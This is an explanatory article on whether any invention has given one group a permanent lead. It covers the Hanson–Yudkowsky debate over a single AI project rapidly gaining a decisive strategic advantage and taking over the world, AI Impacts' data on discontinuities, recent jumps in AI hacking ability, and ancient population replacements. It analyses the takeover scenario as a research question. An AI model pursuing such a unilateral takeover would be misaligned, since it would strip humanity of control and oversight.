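# Historical technological leads: has any invention let one group permanently separate from the rest?

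## What a permanent technological lead would be

A group, whether a species, a people, a state or a firm, has a technological lead when it can do something that other groups cannot yet do, or can do it better or more cheaply. Leads normally shrink through diffusion, the spread of a technology to groups that did not invent it, by trade, imitation, migration or spying. But some inventions may have put one group so far ahead that the others could never catch up. Whether any has done so is a historical question that now also bears on artificial intelligence, because some researchers expect the first project with a sufficiently capable system to leave everyone else behind for good.

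Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, examined past technological leads in two blog posts in June 2008. In *History of Transition Inequality*, he compared what the first movers had gained from multicellular life, the human brain, farming and industry. In *Outside View of Singularity*, he considered the worry that "an AI in some basement" might grow within weeks until it could take over the world. He thought this unlikely because first movers had gained less with each transition. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who then shared the blog with Hanson, disagreed, and the two debated it late that year. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the exchange.

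Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on a lot, including that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century. They disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put that chance below 1 percent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 percent.

Much of the argument concerned takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Yudkowsky expected takeoff to be fast, taking weeks or hours rather than years or decades, and local, happening inside one project. Most critics objected to the speed, but Hanson objected to the locality. Locality is what matters for a lead, because if every project in the world took off together in an afternoon, none of them would gain on the others. Yudkowsky had asked whether a small group with an early advantage in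 self-replicating nanotechnology could "outrun the world", and he thought AI was more likely to make this possible. In 2011 he and Hanson debated a motion that compared AI with earlier technologies. As Hanson gave it in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, the motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world than the first movers in farming and industry had of theirs.

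### Measuring a lead

A lead is how far one group is ahead of the next in a technology. People commonly measure it in three ways. The first is the number of years since the leader was where the follower is now. The second is the number of useful ideas that only the leader knows. The third is output or power, meaning how much more the leader can produce or can force others to do.

Different units for measuring a lead can give different results even in a very simple case. Suppose workshop A knows every technique that workshop B knows and some more, and each workshop's output is proportional to the number of techniques it knows. At the start, A knows 20 techniques and finds 5 a year, while B knows 15. Some years later, A knows 60 and finds 10 a year, while B knows 50.

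| | At the start | Some years later |
|---|---|---|
| Techniques A knows | 20 | 60 |
| Techniques B knows | 15 | 50 |
| A's lead in years | 1 | 1 |
| A's lead in ideas | 5 | 10 |
| A's lead in output | 33% | 20% |

In both periods B knows what A knew a year earlier, so A's lead in years is unchanged, but its lead in ideas has doubled and its lead in output has shrunk. Whether A is "pulling away" or B is "catching up" therefore depends on the unit. In real cases, B will often also know a few things that A does not, so each group leads the other in some ideas.

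Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, had a long lead in years and ideas that produced almost no lead in output. Hanson raised the case because Engelbart's plan looked like the ideal way to get a runaway lead. His team would build computer tools, use them to build better tools, and so on. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, years before most people would use any of them. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson argued that most tools need thousands of small insights on top of the few big ones, and that these usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart could not have outpaced the rest of the world, but he thought this was because better software did little for the part of the work that went on inside the engineers' heads.

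Even a very short lead might give a group enormous power. Yudkowsky imagined a hundred groups working on self-replicating nanomachines, with one group succeeding a week before the rest. By one published calculation, some machines of this kind could spread through the Earth in two days, so a week might be enough to win everything. He then partly retracted this conclusion, because replicators alone do not let their owner govern anybody. That takes weapons or surveillance, which need a great deal of further design work, and a week might be far too short to do it. The length of a lead is therefore a poor guide to the power it gives unless we also know what the leader can do in that time.

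The size of a lead also depends on what counts as output. Hanson estimated that Western Europeans gained less than a factor of 2.5 in number of descendants, relative to everyone else, by starting the Industrial Revolution. He added that they gained more in GDP.

### Head starts and separations

Most technological leads are head starts, in which one group gets a technology first and others get it later. Much discussion of technology races considers only who gets there first. *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race*, a paper from the American research organization RAND, criticizes US national security circles for treating competition with China as a sprint to build the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with broadly human-level abilities. The paper instead proposes a "diffusion marathon", in which the spread of AI matters more than the date of a single invention.

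A separation is a gap that the groups that are behind cannot close. It can be displacement, domination or divergence, depending on what happens to those groups.

In displacement, the leading group's descendants replace or absorb the other group. In the most complete example, which is very old, our form of life seems to have eliminated all trace of any other form on Earth, as Hanson noted. Total displacement is permanent because nobody is left to catch up. Partial displacement is harder to classify. If some of the earlier inhabitants survive and learn the newcomers' technique, the technological gap has closed, but the newcomers' share of later generations may stay larger than it would have been without their early lead.

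In domination, the leading group rules the other by force. A technological lead can help, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient. Afonso de Albuquerque seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal by 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers and, as Kokotajlo (2020) points out, with no obvious European advantage in technology over India, China or the Middle East. In a post written at the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz lists the wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was far more powerful but failed to get the political outcome it wanted. The post also cites the people of North Sentinel, a small island in the Bay of Bengal, who have stone-age technology and have violently resisted attempts at contact. No industrial country has imposed its will on them. Outsiders have little to gain on the island and strong moral reasons not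 to conquer it, which weakens the example, but it still shows that a huge gap in capability can exist for a long time without the stronger side ruling the weaker.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the AI debate its standard term for a lead large enough to dominate everyone, a "decisive strategic advantage". *Superintelligence* (2014) defines it as a level of technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve ...", where "it" is the leading project or system. A state could have such an advantage and decline to use it, and the definition doesn't specify how long the advantage must last. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The entry adds that domination may require much more than the power to destroy, since the ruler may have to be safe from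 present and future attacks.

The term "decisive strategic advantage" is hard to apply to the past. Participants in Katja Grace's online reading group on Bostrom's chapter (*Superintelligence 7*, 2014) could not agree on whether the Spanish had such an advantage in sixteenth-century America, or whether the United States had one in the first year of the atomic bomb.

Divergence is a gap in output or capability that keeps widening while both groups carry on, with no conquest needed. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) examines this possibility. It uses its title as a term for a lead in AGI that economic feedback widens until rivals can no longer catch up. Better AI brings in more income, which pays for more AI. The report explicitly distinguishes this from a temporary head start. An essay of the same title, by the same author, defines it for simulation as a hundredfold income gap that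 is still widening.

In that essay, the gap can keep growing even when the technology spreads fairly freely, because the richer side builds infrastructure faster than the poorer side can respond. This mechanism matters well beyond AI. A historian who finds that a technique spread cannot assume that output converged. The opposing view, which RAND also sets out, is that rivals can invest, imitate and reallocate resources too, so early advantages tend to erode.

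### When a gap counts as permanent

The historical record is finite, so it can't show that a gap will last forever. A reasonable test of permanence is whether the gap outlasts the period in which the followers had access to the technology, a motive to copy it and the means to do so. They had access if they could buy the technology, study it, steal it or hire someone who understood it. They had a motive if copying it would have left them better off by their own standards. The means are materials, skilled people and money.

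The length of a technological lead should be measured from when copying becomes possible and worthwhile for the group that is behind. The North Sentinelese are thousands of years behind in most technologies, but their case is almost no evidence about permanence because they have had very little access to outside technology and have shown no wish for more. A gap between two groups that have never met is also uninformative, however wide it is, because the group that is behind has had no chance to copy.

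How long a lead must last to count as more than an ordinary delay depends on the technology. The best measure is how long comparable groups took to copy it. If three neighbors of the inventor took thirty years each, and a fourth has had the same opportunities for two centuries and still lacks the technique, an ordinary delay does not explain the gap.

A lead is harder to classify when the leader is the reason the followers lack access or means. A conqueror may forbid a subject people to make weapons, and a firm may keep its process secret. A gap that the leader can hold open at will seems to count as separation, but it lasts only as long as the leader's control. If the followers catch up quickly once that control weakens, then the ban or the secret, rather than the technology, separated the two groups.

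A technological lead that has lasted so far is not necessarily permanent. In 1948 the United States was still the only country with the atomic bomb, but the Soviet Union tested its own a year later. A claim of permanence is refuted if even one follower catches up, and it only becomes more plausible with each decade in which followers had a fair chance to catch up and did not. The exception is when one group has completely displaced the other, because that outcome is already final.

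### Which group is ahead of which

How large a lead an invention produces depends on which group we count as the leader. Britain began the Industrial Revolution, but Hanson argued that it did not gain much on the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe as a whole gained more substantially on outsiders. Britain's lead over France and Europe's lead over Asia may have differed in size, in how long they lasted and in why they ended, so whether the steam engine gave "its inventors" a lasting lead depends on who that phrase refers to. Hanson's explanation was that groups find it harder to displace one another when they rely on each other's trade and knowledge.

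Yudkowsky remarked that humanity as a species is already in a runaway ascent relative to the rest of the biosphere, though it does not look especially fast from the inside. This is little evidence about whether one human group could pull away from the others in the same way, because all humans share the lead over chimpanzees and other species.

A state's advantage need not belong to any particular group within it. In the discussion of the atomic bomb, Grace thought the United States might plausibly have used it to dominate the world, but that any small group involved in the project would have found this hard. Size matters for firms too. The same discussion considered an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. One participant thought this too strict, since the team would not need half of the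 world economy and a well-chosen part, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, might be enough. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied that even a 10,000-fold gain would leave the team with only a modest fraction of world output, and that after a 1,000-fold gain it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. Christiano's figures measured economic size, whereas the participant's objection was about power.

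### Four questions for each case

The same four questions then apply to any historical lead, beginning with how big it was. The answer should specify the two groups and the unit, and use more than one unit where possible, since a lead of many years may have given the leading group very little extra power.

Whether a lead is permanent depends on how long it lasts once other groups are able and willing to copy the invention. The count should start then, which is often later than the date of the invention.

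According to Hanson, information leaks and shared standards narrow the leading competitor's margin, while legal barriers to sharing and designs that depend on a few crucial choices tend to widen it. Yudkowsky distinguished three kinds of technological landscape. On a smooth one, nobody wins everything even if all the competitors keep their work secret. On a steep one, secrecy lets one competitor pull ahead and dominate, and sharing prevents this. On one with cliffs, a single further discovery gives its owner the option of taking over even after everyone has shared what they had. He put nanotechnology in the steep category and AI in the one with cliffs. Hanson replied that such a large exception to the record of earlier technologies needed a very good additional argument, which he had not yet seen.

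A technological lead can end because the followers catch up, either by copying the technology or by reaching the same result another way. It can also end because the leader collapses or the technology stops mattering, in which case the followers may never have learned to do what the leader did.

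## How large past jumps in technology were

A large jump in a technology does not have to produce a long lead. Suppose a mill doubles its output overnight by running a belt the other way. If the neighbors can see the belt, every mill in the valley may have doubled its output a week later. Suppose another mill improves by 2 percent a year with a recipe that its owner keeps secret. After 35 years without a jump, it produces twice as much as mills that did not improve, whose owners still don't know the recipe.

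The size of a jump, measured against a technology's own past, is a rough guide to how long one group's lead over others would last if nobody copied the leader or sped up. If a jump equals a century of ordinary progress, competitors who can't copy it and who keep to the old pace will need a century to catch up.

### Measuring a jump in years

The research group AI Impacts has tried to measure past jumps in technology, which it calls discontinuities, to help judge whether AI might advance suddenly. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) collects the results, and its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes the procedure.

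The researchers first chose a measure with historical data, such as the pounds of cotton one worker could clean in a day. For each new record, they decided whether the previous trend was a straight line or an exponential curve and how far back it went, then calculated its average yearly rate. They worked out how many years the new advance would have taken at that rate and subtracted the years that had actually passed since the previous record. Because of this subtraction, a century without progress followed by a century's worth of progress all at once does not count as a discontinuity.

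Superconductors make a good worked case. These materials carry electricity with no resistance, but only when they are cold, so physicists look for ones that work at higher temperatures. The first, mercury, worked below 4.2 kelvin (K, degrees above absolute zero) in 1911. By 1986 the record was 35 K, which is an average gain of 0.41 K a year. In 1987 a ceramic containing yttrium, barium and copper reached 93 K. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* therefore gives the size of the jump as

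(93 − 35) ÷ 0.41 − 1 ≈ 140 years.

Another ceramic reached 105 K in the same year. At the old rate, those 12 degrees would have taken 29 years, but AI Impacts counts only 10, apparently because the jump to 93 K had already raised the average rate of progress. The first of several large steps therefore accounts for most of the years counted.

AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it equals at least 10 years of progress at the previous rate, and large if it equals at least 100. A researcher also judged whether each discontinuity was "robust", meaning a clear departure from a well-established trend. Columbus's second Atlantic crossing, in 1493, was a 1,465-year jump in speed, but the researcher did not judge it robust. There had been so few earlier crossings that there was hardly a trend to depart from.

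### The ten largest clear cases

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) covers 38 trends from 21 areas of technology. (It gives the number as 37 at the start, but 38 at the end and in all the project's statistics.) Twenty of the trends had at least one discontinuity of ten years or more. Across all the trends, 63 separate events produced 88 discontinuities. Only ten of those events were both large and robust.

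| Advance | Measure | Size in years | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | About 9,000 | Taller Egyptian pyramids within decades |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 | A larger ship after about 40 years |
| First Atlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | Failed within weeks |
| Second Atlantic cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | Cables to most continents by 1880 |
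| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | Germany's own V-2 rocket, 1942 |
| First non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 | Rival teams already preparing |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest span | 132 | Golden Gate Bridge, 1937 |
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | About 7,000 | Soviet bomb, 1949 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 | US missile at full range, 1958 |
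| Yttrium ceramic, 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 | Warmer ceramic the same year |

Before the first transatlantic telegraph cable, a message between London and New York went by ship and took more than a week. The cable carried Queen Victoria's 98-word message in about 16 hours but failed after six weeks, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed*. Intercontinental missiles cut the time to send a weapon from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to about 24 minutes. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery*, the speed of the earliest missiles is uncertain, but a missile slow enough to make the jump smaller than 100 years of progress at the previous rate could not have crossed the ocean.

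### How soon others had the same thing

AI Impacts measured only the size of each jump, but the dates in the last column show that size had little to do with how long the lead lasted. The atomic bomb equaled about 7,000 years of progress in explosives, and the American monopoly lasted four years. The intercontinental missile was a jump of about 500 years and gave the Soviet Union a lead of 15 months. The Soviet Union tested its missile in August 1957, and the United States, which had begun launching its own that year, flew one the full distance in November 1958.

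Some of these leads were short partly because of how the jumps came about. Grace points out that aircraft had been getting faster for years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly far enough. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest liners in 1909. When aircraft gained the range to cross in 1919, they were about four times as fast as the liners. The record jumped, but aviation had improved gradually, and anyone who had kept up was close behind. Several teams were preparing for the same flight, for which the *Daily Mail* had offered a prize. Missiles also had to pass a threshold, because an unpowered projectile can reach another continent only if it is already traveling at thousands of miles per hour.

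The advances that went unmatched longest were ones few people had reason to match. Nobody built anything taller than the tallest Egyptian pyramid for nearly 4,000 years, until the spire of Lincoln Cathedral in 1311. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its holds and ran it at a loss for years. The Paris Gun shelled Paris from 75 miles away, but its payload was small and it could not hit anything smaller than a city. Secrecy may also have kept others from matching the gun, because the German army dismantled the guns and never handed one over to the Allies.

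The telegraph is harder to classify because a cable serves the people at both ends. The eight-year gap between the first two cables was mostly due to a shortage of money and support. By 1880, according to the Progressive Policy Institute, cables centered on London reached India, China, Australia, South Africa and South America. This spread the service widely, but not control of it. The Nation's *The Transatlantic Telegraph Will Concentrate Money and Power* describes the magazine's concern in 1866 about how the cable would affect who held wealth. Even so, none of the ten jumps by itself produced a permanent separation.

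### Objections to the measurements

AI Impacts found a large and robust discontinuity in 12 of the 38 trends it studied, or 32 percent. Its sample contains too many sudden advances because it searched for them. It gathered about ninety suggestions and, according to the magazine Discover, offered between $50 and $500 for strong examples. AI Impacts acknowledges this bias and treats its figures as a loose upper limit on how common such jumps are.

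Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to get a fairer sample by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors presumably didn't choose entries with jumps in mind. Relying mostly on Wikipedia articles, Sempere judged that 19 of the technologies had a discontinuity, 13 might have and 18 probably did not. Twelve of the 50 (24 percent) seemed to have big discontinuities. Sempere guessed that a third of those twelve, or four of the 50, would pass AI Impacts' stricter test.

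A researcher from AI Impacts replied that, of the eight technologies both projects had examined, Sempere had rated seven as plausibly big discontinuities, while AI Impacts had found discontinuities in only three, all large and robust. Quick judgments may therefore overstate the number of jumps. Sempere answered that eight cases are few, and that three out of eight is close to AI Impacts' own figure of 32 percent. Sempere had already argued in the survey that the stricter test leaves out jumps that probably happened but are poorly documented, such as the fall in book prices after the printing press. Grace had left that case out because prices seem to have fallen about as sharply shortly before, when paper replaced parchment. Both surveys suggest that large jumps are uncommon but not extremely rare.

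Whether an invention counts as a jump also depends on the measure. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that in 1946 an additional atomic bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars. TNT had cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. The bomb may therefore have been no advance in cost, although the TNT figure leaves out the casing and other parts of a conventional bomb. The first Atlantic cable was a huge advance for short messages, but a ship was faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) found no jump since 1840 in a line's information capacity multiplied by distance. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in structure heights*, the Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structure ever built, but only 54 years ahead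 of the trend for the tallest one standing.

AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests a reason for this pattern. People search hardest for improvements in what they care about most, and they can usually find many small ones, so progress there is smoother. The project's data fit this fairly well. Trends in product features, such as ship size, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, while trends in all other measures averaged 0.7. But critics replied that a historian with enough measures to choose from can make anything look smooth. The atomic bomb was also important because a single aircraft could destroy a city, which energy per kilogram captures much better than cost per ton of explosive.

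The size of a jump also depends on the trend line used for earlier progress. The record for bridge spans fits neither a straight line nor an exponential curve, and AI Impacts' *Historic trends in bridge span length* found that only five of its eight discontinuities remained under other trend lines, including the George Washington Bridge. The *Great Eastern*'s jump in ship size falls from 400 years of progress at the earlier rate to between 11 and 13 if one assumes that ship sizes were following a hyperbola, a curve that rises ever more steeply toward a fixed date.

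One reader of Sempere's survey objected that progress can be gradual for the people who make it but sudden for everyone else. European shipbuilders improved their vessels over generations, but the Aztecs encountered the improvements all at once. Sempere replied that some jumps in the survey did affect other groups, and gave the example of wartime radar, which made German submarines much less effective. The objection still applies to the method, because a discontinuity score doesn't measure how a technology compares with what other groups have. A technology could score zero and still give one group an enormous lead.

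### Measured jumps in AI

The AI trends in the original investigation were smooth. AlexNet, the neural network that transformed image recognition in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend. Chess programs were never more than about four years ahead of the trend in chess.

The clearest recent jump is in computer hacking. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, most of which measured the ability to exploit known software flaws, into one index. Claude Mythos Preview, which the AI company Anthropic gave to selected organizations in April 2026, was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch AI's later analysis, *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, showed that another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also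 far above the earlier trend.

The evidence is weaker for finding flaws than for exploiting them. In May 2026, 21 major organizations recorded 262 percent more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for this work, so Epoch AI could not tell how much of the increase came from a better model and how much from more searching. Mythos found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited piece of software.

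Seven months of progress is far below the ten years that AI Impacts requires even for a moderate discontinuity. But measuring the jump in years of earlier progress makes it look small, because AI was already improving so quickly. A seven-month jump in something that doubles every seven months doubles it, while a 30-year jump in something that grows by 1 percent a year raises it by only about a third.

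AI ability also has no natural unit like the kelvin. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that the spacing of scores on indices of AI ability depends on modeling assumptions. Converting scores into months does not fully solve this, because a trend that is straight on one scale may be curved on another, which would change the new model's distance from it. The size of a jump also depends on the comparison group. In *Claude Mythos #3*, the blogger thezvi describes Ramez Naam's analysis of a general index, in which Mythos broke the trend for Anthropic's models but not for the industry. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disputed whether that analysis was meaningful.

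Other recent AI measurements show progress speeding up, which is different from a single jump. The evaluation organization METR tracks the length of software tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a person would take. According to *METR Time Horizons*, that length used to double every seven months but doubled about every three and a half months among more recent models. However, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found no acceleration on one of its four measures, a set of unusual programming tasks that allow few attempts.

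In the older cases, faster progress often coincided with a jump. Grace counted 15 trends whose rate of progress had changed sharply, and in 14 of them a change coincided with a discontinuity. A faster rate may not last, though. The record temperature for superconductivity rose from 35 K to above 130 K between 1986 and 1993. The record at ordinary pressure then stood for more than 30 years, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Superconducting temperature record set at ordinary pressures*.

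## Populations that replaced others: early humans and first farmers

None of the ten jumps in AI Impacts' list removed the people who lacked the new technology, but some older advances may have come close. In the past 50,000 years, *Homo sapiens* replaced every other human species. Farmers then replaced most of the foragers (people who live by hunting, fishing and gathering) in Europe and much of sub-Saharan Africa. In the third millennium BC, people descended from herders of the steppes north of the Black Sea replaced many of Europe's farmers. These replacements come closer to permanent separation than any other cases in human history. DNA from ancient bones shows how complete each one was, but it gives much weaker evidence on whether an invention was responsible.

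### The end of the other human species

*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years. For most of that time, Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia, and their close relatives the Denisovans lived farther east. Some groups of *Homo sapiens* left Africa early, but today's Eurasians trace most of their ancestry to a small population that left about 50,000 years ago, according to *Major expansion in the human niche preceded out of Africa dispersal*. The Neanderthals had disappeared by about 40,000 years ago, but it is much less certain when the Denisovans did.

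Before the Neanderthals disappeared, some of them had children with *Homo sapiens*. These children inherited long stretches of Neanderthal DNA, which broke into shorter pieces with each later generation, so the length of the pieces shows how long ago the mixing happened. Sümer, Rougier and colleagues (2024), in *Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture*, applied this method to people who lived about 45,000 years ago at Ranis in Germany. They found that the mixing took place 56 to 98 generations before these people lived, or between 45,000 and 49,000 years ago, assuming 29 years per generation.

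People outside Africa now get 2 to 3 percent of their DNA from Neanderthals. The Denisovan share reaches about 5 percent in Papuans, according to *Introgressed mitochondrial fragments from archaic hominins alter nuclear genome function*. Modern humans therefore displaced both groups almost completely.

Mixing also seems to have been rare. Tsoupas, Quilodrán and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Neanderthal ancestry patterns through successive population expansions in Europe*, simulated the spread of *Homo sapiens* across Europe to find the interbreeding rate that best reproduced the Neanderthal DNA in 715 ancient people. They estimated that fewer than 0.8 percent of contacts between the two species produced fertile offspring. For later contacts between foragers and farmers, they estimated a gene flow rate of about 5 percent, though with great uncertainty.

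The surviving evidence of mixing between *Homo sapiens* and Neanderthals is one-sided. All 13 sequenced *Homo sapiens* from Eurasia who lived more than 40,000 years ago had Neanderthal ancestry. But Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues (2026) report in *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* that none of the 16 sequenced Neanderthals from the species' last 10,000 years had a recent *Homo sapiens* ancestor. Perhaps the children of mixed couples mostly grew up among *Homo sapiens*.

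Belonging to the species that survived did not guarantee that a group would leave descendants. The people of Ranis were part of a population of a few hundred that also lived in what is now Czechia. Sümer and colleagues found no trace of that population in any later one.

### Why the Neanderthals disappeared

*A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* (Amadei, Lin and Fattorini, 2025) groups explanations for the Neanderthals' disappearance into population decline, the environment, competition and absorption. Several could be true at once.

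Neanderthals were few, with estimates of their total number ranging from 5,000 to 150,000, according to *Pathways at the Iberian crossroads*. Small, isolated groups can die out through inbreeding or bad luck, even without a rival. But slow genetic decay is unlikely to have been the main cause of the Neanderthals' extinction, because Bossoms Mesa and colleagues found that harmful mutations had not built up in later Neanderthals, and a 45,000-year-old individual from Goyet in Belgium showed no sign of recent inbreeding.

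It is similarly difficult to explain the Neanderthals' disappearance by climate. *The Neanderthal niche space of Western Eurasia* estimates that the area with a suitable climate was small when they disappeared, but about as small around 65,000, 153,000 and 270,000 years ago, when they survived. There had also been an earlier replacement among the Neanderthals themselves. *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals* reports that late Neanderthals across Europe descend largely from a population that began to spread from southwestern France about 65,000 years ago. The study links this change to climate, so one population can replace another with no known technological lead.

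In the absorption model of Amadei and colleagues, small numbers of *Homo sapiens* keep joining Neanderthal groups. Neither species has an advantage, but *Homo sapiens* is far more numerous, and its genes almost completely replace those of the Neanderthals within 10,000 to 30,000 years. The two species probably overlapped in Europe for less time than that, although the model also allows for much earlier contacts. A more serious problem is that late Neanderthals should have carried *Homo sapiens* DNA from recent mixing, and nobody has found any yet.

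The remaining explanation is competition. The proposed advantages include language, better hunting, larger social networks and cumulative culture. Culture is cumulative when each generation adds to what it has learned, until the group has skills that no single person could have invented. Researchers call this the ratchet effect, according to *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*.

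Cumulative culture could have decided the outcome even if the two species were equally able. Kumata, Kadowaki and Wakano (2026), in *The effect of spatial bottleneck on human eco-cultural range expansion*, model two species that reproduce, move and learn in exactly the same way. Leaving migration aside, the Neanderthal population grows at the rate

r × (1 − (N + bS) ÷ M) per person,

where r is the growth rate on empty land, N and S are the numbers of Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* per square kilometer, b is how strongly the two species compete, and M is the number of people the land can feed. The same equation, with N and S exchanged, governs *Homo sapiens*. M depends on skill. In the paper's example, which is only illustrative, M is 20 for a group with few skilled members and 50 for a group with many, and b is one half.

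If both species have low skill, each settles at about 13 people per square kilometer and they coexist. In the example, a species needs 26 people per square kilometer to have enough skilled members for the higher level, so neither can get there from 13. Suppose that *Homo sapiens* has somehow reached 50 in one region. Each of them uses half as much of the Neanderthals' resources as another Neanderthal would, so 50 of them have the same effect as 25 extra Neanderthals. The land can feed only 20 Neanderthals at their level of skill, so their numbers fall to zero. Migrants from that region then raise the density of *Homo sapiens* in the next one above 26, and the replacement spreads.

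The model assumes the first dense population, so it does not explain why *Homo sapiens* reached that density first. It shows that a lead in skill can become permanent when it also brings greater numbers, because the other group dies out before it can catch up. But the advance can stall at the end of a narrow corridor, where the newcomers spread out and may become too thinly settled to keep their skills. Kumata and colleagues suggest this as a reason that a technique for making very small stone blades spread from the Levant into Sinai but not on into northeastern Africa.

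### An invention or a biological difference

Other people can copy an invention but not a biological advantage. If *Homo sapiens* replaced the Neanderthals because of inherited abilities, the case is weak evidence about whether an invention can permanently separate one group of people from another. Language is hard to classify because each language is learned but the capacity to learn one is inherited.

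Candidates for a biological difference include the genes NOVA1 and TKTL1. *A humanized NOVA1 splicing factor alters mouse vocal communications* reports that mice with the *Homo sapiens* form of NOVA1 made different calls. Earlier laboratory experiments suggested that the *Homo sapiens* form of TKTL1 greatly increases the number of neurons in the front of the brain.

Molz, Lana Alberro and colleagues tested the claim about TKTL1 in living people in *Evaluating the effects of archaic protein-altering variants in living human adults* (2025). Among about 450,000 participants in the UK Biobank, a large medical database, they found 62 carriers of the archaic form. Five carriers had usable brain scans, and their measurements mostly fell within the middle of the normal range. Of nine men who had only the archaic form, four had a college or university degree. The samples are small, but a single decisive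 mutation in TKTL1 now looks unlikely. Many genes with small effects could still add up to a large difference.

The timing is some evidence for a cultural explanation. *Major expansion in the human niche* found that people in Africa began to use a much wider range of habitats, from forests to deserts, about 70,000 years ago. That was some 230,000 years after *Homo sapiens* appeared, but before the successful dispersal. New skills or larger populations would explain such a late change more easily than the biology the species started with, though a later genetic change might also explain it. *Lithic Miniaturization Provides a Signature of an MIS4‐3 Southern Dispersal* proposes that very small stone tools mark this dispersal, in which the newcomers replaced earlier *Homo sapiens* outside Africa as well as the other species. If so, the biology that all *Homo sapiens* shared was not enough to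 explain the newcomers' success.

If modern humans' advantage over the Neanderthals was cultural, this is the strongest known case of a permanent technological lead, though the lead came from a growing stock of skills rather than any one invention. The Neanderthals had thousands of years to copy at least some of these skills, but perhaps too few people to maintain them. If the advantage was biological, the case is a precedent only for contests between species, not between peoples.

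### How geneticists estimate ancestry

All the later replacements took place within *Homo sapiens*, so a difference between species cannot explain them. The evidence for them consists largely of ancestry shares. Suppose that a genetic variant has a frequency of 90 percent among early farmers, 10 percent among local foragers and 74 percent in a later population. If a is the farmers' share of the later population's ancestry, then

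0.90a + 0.10(1 − a) = 0.74,

which gives a = 0.80, or 80 percent.

A single genetic variant is weak evidence because its frequency can also drift by chance, so geneticists combine hundreds of thousands of them. A widely used program, qpAdm, compares the later population and its possible sources with several outside populations. It finds the mixture of sources that best reproduces the later population's relationships to those outside populations, and rejects sets of sources that don't fit.

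Ancestry shares don't measure how many people were killed, because one group can replace another through faster growth alone. Suppose newcomers make up 1 percent of a region's people and grow by 10 percent more than the locals in each generation. After 97 generations, or about 2,800 years, they will make up 99 percent, even if neither group attacks the other. Ancestry estimates can also miss migrations. *The genomic footprints of migration* notes that migrants leave no visible trace if they were genetically similar to the locals or had no children in their new home.

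### Farmers and foragers

Farming came to Europe with people from Anatolia, in modern Turkey. Between 6500 and 4000 BC, their descendants replaced 70 to 100 percent of the local ancestry across most of the continent, according to Olalde, Altena and colleagues (2026), in *Lasting Lower Rhine-Meuse forager ancestry shaped Bell Beaker expansion*. The newcomers reached the Balkans about 8,700 years ago but Denmark only about 5,900 years ago, according to *Population genomics of post-glacial western Eurasia*. These large shifts in ancestry took place west of a line from the Black Sea to the Baltic. In the Baltic region, people took up farming much later, and some went back to hunting and fishing.

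Farming spread mainly because farmers migrated. According to *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating*, forager ancestry would have vanished entirely if foragers had never joined or learned from the farmers. It survived, and its share varies across Europe in a way that fits a low rate of learning. Much of the mixing came after the farmers had settled, as Tsoupas, Reyna-Blanco and colleagues (2025) found for the inland route into central Europe (*Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion*).

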